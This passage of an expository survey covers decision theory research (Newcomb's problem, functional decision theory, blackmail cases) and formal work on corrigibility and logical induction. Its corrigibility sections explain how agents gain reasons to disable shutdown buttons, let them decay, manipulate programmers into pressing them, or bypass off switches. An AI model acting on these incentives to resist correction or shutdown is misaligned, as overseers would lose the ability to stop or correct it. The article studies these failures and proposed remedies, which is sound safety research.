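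An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* compares actions by varying only the action and what it physically causes. The contents of box B are already settled, so the agent assigns the same probability p to the box being full whether it takes one box or both. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so a causal agent takes both whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

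The example also works with a weaker predictor, since on the evidential calculation taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a more practical case, in which programmers who know a system's inner workings can guess with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

### Paying for good news

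These results seem to favour evidential theory, but Soares and Fallenstein described a case in which it performs badly. An AI system that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. He can also predict what the system will do by reading its code. He sends it a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will not pay. He explains this rule in the message.

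Once the message arrives, the evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although its payment has no effect on whether the scandal happened. Before the researcher finds out, the average losses in millions of dollars are

$$\text{an agent that pays: }0.996\times 100+0.004\times 150=100.2$$
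$$\text{an agent that refuses: }0.004\times 150=0.6$$

Anyone who can predict an evidential agent can charge it for good news in this way. A causal agent refuses, because it knows paying would not prevent a scandal.

In an older counterexample to evidential theory, a hidden lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, and an evidential agent gives up smoking to avoid learning that it probably has the lesion. Ellery Eells defended the theory by arguing that an agent that already knows its own desires learns nothing further from its choice. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares called the smoking case "badly confused" and advised philosophers to abandon it. Eells's argument does not help with the researcher's message, because an agent that knows it will pay still has the same reason to pay.

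### Would a machine correct the fault itself?

A causal agent is open to a different kind of blackmail. Suppose the researcher has a virus that would cost both him and the system $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent will pay, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the system were certain to refuse, he would not release it.

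The remedy is for the agent to choose a whole policy in advance and follow it no matter what it observes later. Before the researcher got hold of its code, a causal agent would accept this remedy and would even pay for a way to bind itself to refuse. One might therefore expect a self-modifying machine to repair its own decision theory, in which case people could leave the problem to it.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that self-modification would not fully repair the problem. Suppose the researcher obtained the agent's original code before the agent could modify itself, and now predicts whether that original would have changed itself to refuse payment. A causal agent reasons that its choice has no physical effect on the researcher's copy. It therefore expects the virus to arrive either way and concludes that it should remain able to pay. On one version of the calculation, it would spend $49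 million to avoid the modification that would have protected it. This is a serious argument against leaving the problem for the machine to solve, although it assumes that a very capable machine would keep comparing its options causally while it redesigned everything else.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, combines policy selection with an idea that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had each found independently. The agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm and assumes the output will be the same wherever the algorithm runs. Against a copy, it therefore compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates, though it cares nothing about the copy's payoff. It also refuses the researcher who stole the original code, since the stolen version would reach the same conclusion.

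### Two attempts at a definition

The idea is easy to describe for identical programs but difficult to define in general. Soares and Fallenstein first considered a graph that represents how the agent's algorithm affects the rest of the world, but nobody knew how to build such a graph from a detailed physical description. Their other approach used proofs. Let A() be the agent's algorithm and E() a program that computes what happens in its environment. List the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each policy π, search for a proof in Peano arithmetic of

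$$A()=\pi\;\rightarrow\;E()=o$$

and choose the first policy for which a proof turns up. In the case of the stolen code, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the procedure selects refusal. Nobody has to tell the procedure where the agent's copies are, because the proofs take care of that.

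One difficulty is that in logic a false statement implies every statement. Suppose a program always prints "Low", and we ask whether "High" (worth 3), "Medium" (worth 2) or "Low" (worth 1) would have been best for it. Since one can prove in arithmetic that the program never prints "Medium", one can also prove that *if* it prints "Medium", the outcome is 3. The procedure may therefore name "Medium" as the best choice. The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice, because a proof that it will not select some policy would make it select that policy, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But a general definition of the best action should also work for other programs.

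The procedure can also lose to a less capable opponent. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A person who knows that the program can predict them writes 9. The program predicts this, and its best reply is 1. A program that could not predict its opponent might have done better.

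Soares and Fallenstein accepted that no computer could carry out the unlimited search for proofs, because they were not trying to write a practical program. A more serious problem was that an agent in an uncertain world needs the probability of each outcome given that A() = π. For every policy π it does not choose, that statement is false, so the agent would be reasoning from a contradiction.

### Functional decision theory

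By 2017 MIRI was using a new name, *functional decision theory*, for an approach in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated it with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but anyone who imagines a different answer on one should imagine the same answer on the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other. Yudkowsky and Soares called the connection between the answers *subjunctive dependence*. When an agent following the theory considers a different output, it imagines changes in everything that subjunctively depends on its decision function, but not in things that match only by coincidence.

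The predictor in Newcomb's problem effectively has a model of the agent's decision function. The functional agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one box. It refuses to pay for the message about the scandal, because no prediction of its behaviour caused or prevented the scandal.

There are also cases in which both older theories do badly. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a person dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. If being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often, the average losses are

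$$\text{an agent that will pay: }0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$$
$$\text{an agent that will not: }0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

Once they are safely in the city, causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind.

| Case | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
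| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Message about the scandal | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Virus | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |

Functional decision theory is close to updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a version that, like updateless decision theory, chooses a whole policy, but their paper mostly uses a simpler version that chooses a single action.

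"Cheating Death in Damascus", a related paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein published in a journal in 2020, takes its title from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, but Death has already predicted perfectly where he will be. A functional agent accepts that it cannot escape, so it stays and saves the $1,000. A causal agent keeps changing its mind, because Aleppo looks safer whenever it expects to stay and Damascus looks safer whenever it expects to flee. The philosopher James Joyce proposed that it should settle where the two options look equally good. If survival is worth $1,000,000, that happens when the agent thinks it has a 50.05% chance of staying, and each option then seems to be worth $499,500.

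Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that someone offers this agent a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so using it would give the agent a 50% chance of survival. The causal agent declines because it already calculates its chance of survival as about 50%, even though it knows that Death will be waiting for it.

### How philosophers received it

Many causal theorists accept that their agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis argued that such cases unfairly punish rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the predictor responds only to whether agents will take one box, not to how they reason, and they claimed that functional theory does best in every "fair" problem. But they had no exact definition of fairness. In a footnote they considered a game that punishes anyone who acts as a functional agent would. A functional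 agent always loses this game, although the punishment depends only on actions. They thought the game was unfair but could not say in general how to exclude such cases, so their claim is a conjecture supported by examples.

The theory is hardest to accept when the agent can see that the prediction was wrong. In another of their blackmail cases, the victim loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, and the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so a functional agent refuses. It refuses even after the blackmail letter arrives, when it knows the blackmailer has made one of these rare mistakes and it could avoid losing $1,000,000 by paying $1,000.

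In *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected to recommendations of this kind. He argued that an agent that already knows the outcome of each action should not choose a worse one for the sake of situations that did not occur. He also argued that there is no clear fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, so functional decision theory often gives no definite advice. MacAskill described his post as sloppier than a philosophy paper and said he was not much of a decision theorist. He wrote it to explore why the online rationality community took the theory seriously when academic decision theorists did not.

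Defenders replied online that agents who refuse blackmail and take one box do better on average, and neither side has persuaded the other. Part of the disagreement is about what a decision theory is for. MacAskill's first objection is strong if the question is what a person holding the letter should do, but weaker if the question is what kind of agent to build. A causal theorist would also build an agent that refuses, if it was built before anyone predicted its behaviour. MIRI was mainly interested in the second question, but MacAskill's objection about algorithms applies to both.

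Academic journals reached different verdicts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and, as he wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory*, recommended major revisions and resubmission. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revision. Schwarz thought the theory was wrong, and he published his comments partly to explain why it had trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy.

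Levinstein and Soares (2020) were more successful with *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defended the same theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) said the journal had previously been voted the second best in the field. The abstract of one manuscript version says that evidential and causal decision theory face "fatal counterexamples", while the published abstract says only "counterexamples". Publication shows that specialists considered the argument worth debating, but it does not show that they accepted it.

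Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that he was "pretty sure" MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for the subject. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had examined it seriously, and partly on the absence of good objections. He also said it had won far fewer advocates among philosophers than he would expect of very promising work, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. MacAskill and Schwarz later published criticisms that weaken his argument from the absence of good objections.

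### What remained undefined

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula requires a graph of what depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Judea Pearl had shown how to work out causal connections from observation and experiment, but nobody had a comparable method for connections between algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory and were not sure Pearl's framework could solve it.

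MIRI's researchers considered reasoning about impossible cases a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, so people evidently have workable ways of thinking about such cases. But mathematicians do this before they know which case is impossible, whereas an agent that has already worked out its own choice knows this and must still determine what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

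## How can a machine be built so that it does not resist correction?

Decision theory describes how an agent should pursue its goals, but its programmers may have given it the wrong ones. If so, they will want to change its goals or switch it off, and the agent will usually have a reason to stop them. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that this holds for almost any goal, because an agent achieves more of what it wants if it keeps running and its goals stay the same. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could no longer fetch the coffee.

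Turner and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically in 2021. They asked what agents would do under most rearrangements of their values, and concluded that agents tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this result is of little use for predicting how a particular agent will behave, and that feasible technical measures could remove the threat. Designers don't choose an agent's values at random, so the mathematics cannot show how often real systems would resist. MIRI was looking for such a measure, a way to build an agent whose goals give it no reason to resist.

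*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such an agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to abandon a project.

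*Corrigibility* rejects two simple remedies. One is to penalise deception in the utility function. An agent that would gain by deceiving people would still have a reason to search for deception that the programmers' definition doesn't cover. The paper compares this remedy to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goals. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

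### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied the problem in miniature. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and takes a final action. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

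1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. An illustration with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent's two options are worth

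$$\text{disable the button: }100$$
$$\text{leave it alone: }0.5\times 100+0.5\times 1=50.5$$

so it disables the button, and would do so at any cost below 49.5. If shutting down were worth 200 instead, leaving the button alone would be worth 150 and pressing it 200. The agent would then want someone to shut it down. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do harm on purpose so that the programmers would press it. Soares and colleagues proved both halves of this in general. Whenever the agent can pay to make a press less likely, it will do so if the value of shutdown is low enough, and it will likewise pay to make a press more likely if the value is high enough.

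In this example the programmers could balance the two cases by setting the value of shutdown to 100. But if the agent then won a lottery and could do work worth 1,000, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. *Utility indifference*, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from Armstrong, recalculates the balance for each possible first action a:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$
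$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

In the illustration, the correction f is 100 − 1 = 99. Shutting down is now worth 1 + 99 = 100, the same as normal work, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button or by pressing it. If normal work became worth 1,000, the correction would rise to 999. The agent still shuts down after a press, because f does not depend on its final action and so cannot change which final action is best. Before the button is pressed, the agent will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

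### Where indifference fails

Now suppose the button needs upkeep that costs 1. If the agent pays, normal work is worth 99, and the correction becomes 99 − 1 = 98:

$$\text{maintain the button: }0.5\times 99+0.5\times(1+98)=99$$
$$\text{let it decay: }100$$

The agent lets the button decay, and a large penalty for a broken button would not change that. If U_S assigned −1,000,000 to a press that fails to stop the agent, the correction for letting the button decay would be 100 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,100. The penalty and the correction would still add up to 100.

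Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent would give up its ability to shut down for any gain in normal work, however small, and however much U_S values that ability. In their example, an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a construction site would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. The first requirement listed in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explanation of the technique, is that the AI should want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself. The correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed but gives it no reason to keep the switch.

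The method also gives the agent a strange incentive to arrange its own shutdown when it has bad luck. Before it sees whether the button has been pressed, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of E[U_N | no press], as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent calculates that building the arm is worth 10. It therefore builds the arm, although this does nothing to make heads more likely. An evidential agent makes a similar mistake when it gives up value to get good news.

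An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to behaving destructively after every disappointing result, so that people would shut it down. If it realised that the programmers would shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions would cause instead of what they would be evidence for. They were less hopeful about the upkeep problem, because the method depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids the upkeep problem, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

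"Corrigibility" called the shutdown problem "wide-open" for other reasons too. The fourth and fifth conditions conflict, since an agent that keeps its shutdown button working has to give up some normal work. Nobody knew how much it should give up. There had to be a limit, because otherwise the agent might spend huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It was also unclear what shutting down means for an agent in the middle of constructing a building. If it stops its machines at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take the building apart first, part of the agent must keep running for days.

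The proofs are short and cover only one way of combining two utility functions, in a model with two actions, so they do not show that the five conditions are impossible to meet. Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's group at Berkeley started from the remedy that Soares and colleagues had rejected. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a robot aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

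Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot gives a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. A person who knows the true value and decides rationally will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the options are worth

$$\text{act at once: }0.6\times 10-0.4\times 10=2$$
$$\text{switch itself off: }0$$
$$\text{let the person decide: }0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6$$

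Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that letting a rational person decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This improves on indifference because the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. The result depends on the person's decision carrying information. If the robot treated a press as a random event, such as a lightning strike, it would at best be indifferent.

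People also make mistakes. If the person in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot bypasses the switch once e exceeds 40%. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will bypass it once e exceeds 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a more realistic kind of error, which becomes less likely as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to leave the decision to the person is

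$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track U. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that its plan is good or bad. Sometimes the incentive should be small. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

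Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty lowers the value a robot can produce, and that this loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They acknowledged that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

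Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates a person's utility from the preferences the person communicates. A robot dealing with a fully rational person never disables its switch. With a less rational person, the robot must be uncertain about that utility to leave the switch alone, but uncertainty is not enough by itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the person and the robot each have private information. If the person cannot see something the robot can, a press of the switch is weaker evidence about whether the robot's action is good. The paper also warns that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to raise them may still be a cause for concern.

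### What if the machine's model is wrong?

Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI, turned the complaint about opiates into a formal example. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns a person's goal while pursuing it. CIRL is the general theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, the programmers make a sign error in the formula they give the machine for how its reward depends on what the person wants.

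A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One machine in ten uses the wrong formula, 2 + 52θ. It calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person advises. Half the time, the result is a loss of 50. These losses occur in 5% of all cases and lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the best possible results in the other 95% can make up.

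Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. Although the faulty machine is uncertain about θ, it is certain that continuing is better than stopping for every value of θ. The guarantee in the off-switch game assumes that the machine's beliefs about the person's goal are correct given the evidence, which isn't true of a machine with the wrong formula.

Carey then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
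|---|---|
| Program the machine to obey every shutdown command | Works, with an average value of 0.9, unless the machine can avoid the situation in which people can give the command |
| Give a large reward for shutting down | The machine always shuts down, even when its formula is correct, and produces nothing |
| Make shutting down worth as much as carrying on | Works if avoiding the button costs the machine a little, and fails if it gains a little |

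If a machine can gain a little by using the button's parts for something else, this simple form of utility indifference fails for the same reason as in the upkeep example.

Carey concluded that safety should depend on something much smaller than a faultless model, such as one short piece of code that people have verified. People need a shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong, which is when the off-switch theorem may not apply. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later LessWrong post, replies that, as far as its author knows, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues never believed their theory solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. They had listed errors in the model as future work. The post suggests that practical systems will need some of both approaches, but that nobody has a good theory for combining them.

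### Learners that ignore interruptions

Armstrong also worked with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind on machines that learn by trial and error. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions make going out seem less rewarding than it really is, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

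The solution is to override the robot's choice of action for a while instead of changing its task. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, after many such interruptions, it still learns to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This depends on how it updates its estimate Q of how good each action a is in each state s. Suppose an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, and γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. Two standard methods then move the estimate towards

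$$\text{Q-learning: }r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$
$$\text{Sarsa: }r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates with the best next action, whatever the agent actually does, so a person overriding the agent does not affect what it learns. Sarsa updates with the action that actually follows, even when a person forced that action, so it learns that some states lead to interruptions and may avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible by having it update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

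The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and they guarantee good behaviour only in the long run. Early on, the agent must sometimes ignore an interruption so that it can explore, but the probability that it obeys rises towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that no computer could run, in any deterministic environment that a program can compute. They did not know whether methods that adjust the policy directly could always be made to work.

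MIRI explained in 2016 that utility indifference deals with changes to an agent's goals, while interruptibility deals with interventions in its behaviour. The difference matters because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the programmers chose the correct reward, whereas corrigibility is most important when they didn't. Their result shows that interruptions need not teach a learner to resist, but it does not cover a system that has a mistaken goal and understands what the interrupt button does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test, in which an agent on a grid can press a button that prevents interruptions and a safe agent leaves it alone.

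### Formal work since 2019

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, returned to agents that maximise utility and constructed a safety layer for them. Unlike the agent in the upkeep example, these agents have a reason to protect the main parts of the layer. Holtman's proof applies to a large class of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, other forces could still break the safety features. How an agent should behave after a partly successful attack remained an open problem.

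In 2024, Elliott Thornley generalized the original difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates one of his theorems, about an agent that can prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, and that its preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also assumes that these preferences meet a weakened form of one of the standard conditions on choices between gambles, and that the agent plans by working backwards from its last decision. Under these and two further assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected result of the button staying unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably cause it.

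An agent can escape the theorem while keeping its assumptions only if it has no preference either way. Exact indifference meets this requirement, but an advantage of 1 on either side creates a preference. If the agent instead regards the two results as incomparable, a small advantage need not do so. Such gaps in preference are one of three departures from standard theory in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), along with uncertainty about what people want and utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. The paper also requires that a person's preferences about the task and about shutdown be independent. Gaps in preference can remove a reason to interfere with the button, but they do not by themselves give the agent a reason to maintain it.

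In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose building AI that wants to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control and gained access to its own shutdown button, it would press the button and do no further harm. The proposal deliberately violates the third of the 2015 conditions. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

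Nayebi (2025) makes the most ambitious claim, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent has five separate utility functions, for deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that an improvement in a lower-ranked function cannot outweigh a loss in a higher one. If preserving the switch counted for 1,000 and the task for at most 100, the agent in the upkeep example would give up 1 to keep its button. Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, he proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if the agent has learned each function with a small average error and plans slightly less than optimally.

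A guarantee for small errors would not cover a sign error like Carey's, which is large. The ranking also has to avoid the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about, and it works only if the deference function measures what people mean by deference. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by the five conditions from 2015.

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent in any way, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A randomised algorithm can, however, efficiently check whether the agent stays corrigible over a fixed number of steps.

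## How can a reasoner hold probabilities about mathematical facts?

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a post on the mathematics blog n-Category Café, uses the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, which nobody knows. A sensible probability that this digit is 7 would be 10%, since nobody knows a quick way to predict late digits and each digit seems to turn up about a tenth of the time. But standard probability theory permits only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π.

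An agent that reasons about computer programs, including itself, constantly faces this problem because it often cannot run a program to the end or prove what it will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. You may know the program but not its input, which might depend on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may know both but not have had time to work out the result. More thinking can resolve the second kind of uncertainty without any new observation, but it can't tell you how the coin landed. The 2014 agenda called the second kind *logical uncertainty*.

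### Why coherence asks too much

Haim Gaifman gave the standard definition of consistent beliefs about logic in 1964. Let P(φ) be the probability a reasoner gives to statement φ, and T a theory such as Peano arithmetic. The beliefs are *coherent* if they meet three conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
3. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

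It follows that if φ implies ψ, then P(φ) cannot be greater than P(ψ). If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because the first statement cannot be true while the second is false. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of every other theorem, however long its proof, and no program can compute coherent probabilities for the whole of arithmetic.

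The usual argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone whose probabilities are incoherent, through a set of bets called a Dutch book. But as Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, a bookmaker can do this just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not. If you sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated that it is a 7 can take 90 cents from you without risk, but this doesn't show that 10% was a foolish estimate.

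I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later proposals, including one by Ian Hacking in 1967 and one by Christiano in 2014, required P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) only after someone had proved that φ implies ψ, which left open what the probabilities should be before then. In 2012 Demski described a program whose probabilities become coherent as its running time approaches infinity. But a program can eventually be right about every theorem even if its earlier guesses are worthless. For example, it can give every statement a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when it finds a proof.

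### The two papers of April 2016

In April 2016 MIRI released two papers that solved separate parts of the problem. Open Philanthropy later sent both out for review.

*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, dealt with relations between statements. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability a reasoner gives to φ on its nth day of thinking. The reasoner is *inductively coherent* if the probability of a contradiction approaches 0 and two further conditions hold for any sequence that a program can write down quickly. If each statement in the sequence provably implies the next, Pₙ(φₙ) must converge. If the sequence consists of triples of statements, and for each triple it is provable that exactly one statement is true, the sum of the nth triple's probabilities on day n must approach 1.

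Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. On day n, an inductively coherent reasoner assigns probabilities to the three possible outputs for input n. Once n is large, these probabilities add up to nearly 1, even though running the program would take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that such a reasoner's beliefs become fully coherent in the limit. But the requirement on these three probabilities concerns only their sum. If the program outputs 2 nine times out of ten, with no other pattern, the reasoner could still give each output a probability of one third.

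*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, dealt with such frequencies. In its setting, a learner predicts the results of long calculations after seeing the results of shorter ones. The learner could follow the forecasting method with the best record so far, but results can take so long to arrive that it has to make many related predictions in the meantime.

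*Logical Induction* gives the example of claims that come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each batch depends on a different distant digit of π, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A forecaster that cannot calculate the digits should give each claim 50%. If only the fourth batch is true, then 90% of the first 1,111 claims are true, but only 9% of all 11,111 are. A rival that always said 90% would look excellent after the fourth batch and terrible after the fifth, though its skill had not changed. Judging forecasters on predictions spaced so widely that each result is known before the next prediction counts avoids this problem. Here that would mean counting one claim per batch.

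The two methods are hard to combine. A learner that estimates the frequencies of prg's three outputs separately might assign 30% to each, for a total of only 90%. It could scale these numbers up to total 100%, but each statement about prg is also related to countless other statements. For example, if a second program gives a certain output only when prg outputs 0, the probability of that output must not exceed the probability that prg outputs 0. Adjusting the probabilities to satisfy one relation can violate another, and the learner does not have a complete list of the relations.

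### Beliefs as prices

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published that September, treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 30% on some day, anyone may buy shares from it or sell shares to it at 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* produces theorems. By day n, it might have produced every theorem with a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters.

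A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy and sell, given the prices so far. The theory considers only *efficiently computable* traders, whose running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. This excludes traders that could profit only by doing an enormous calculation.

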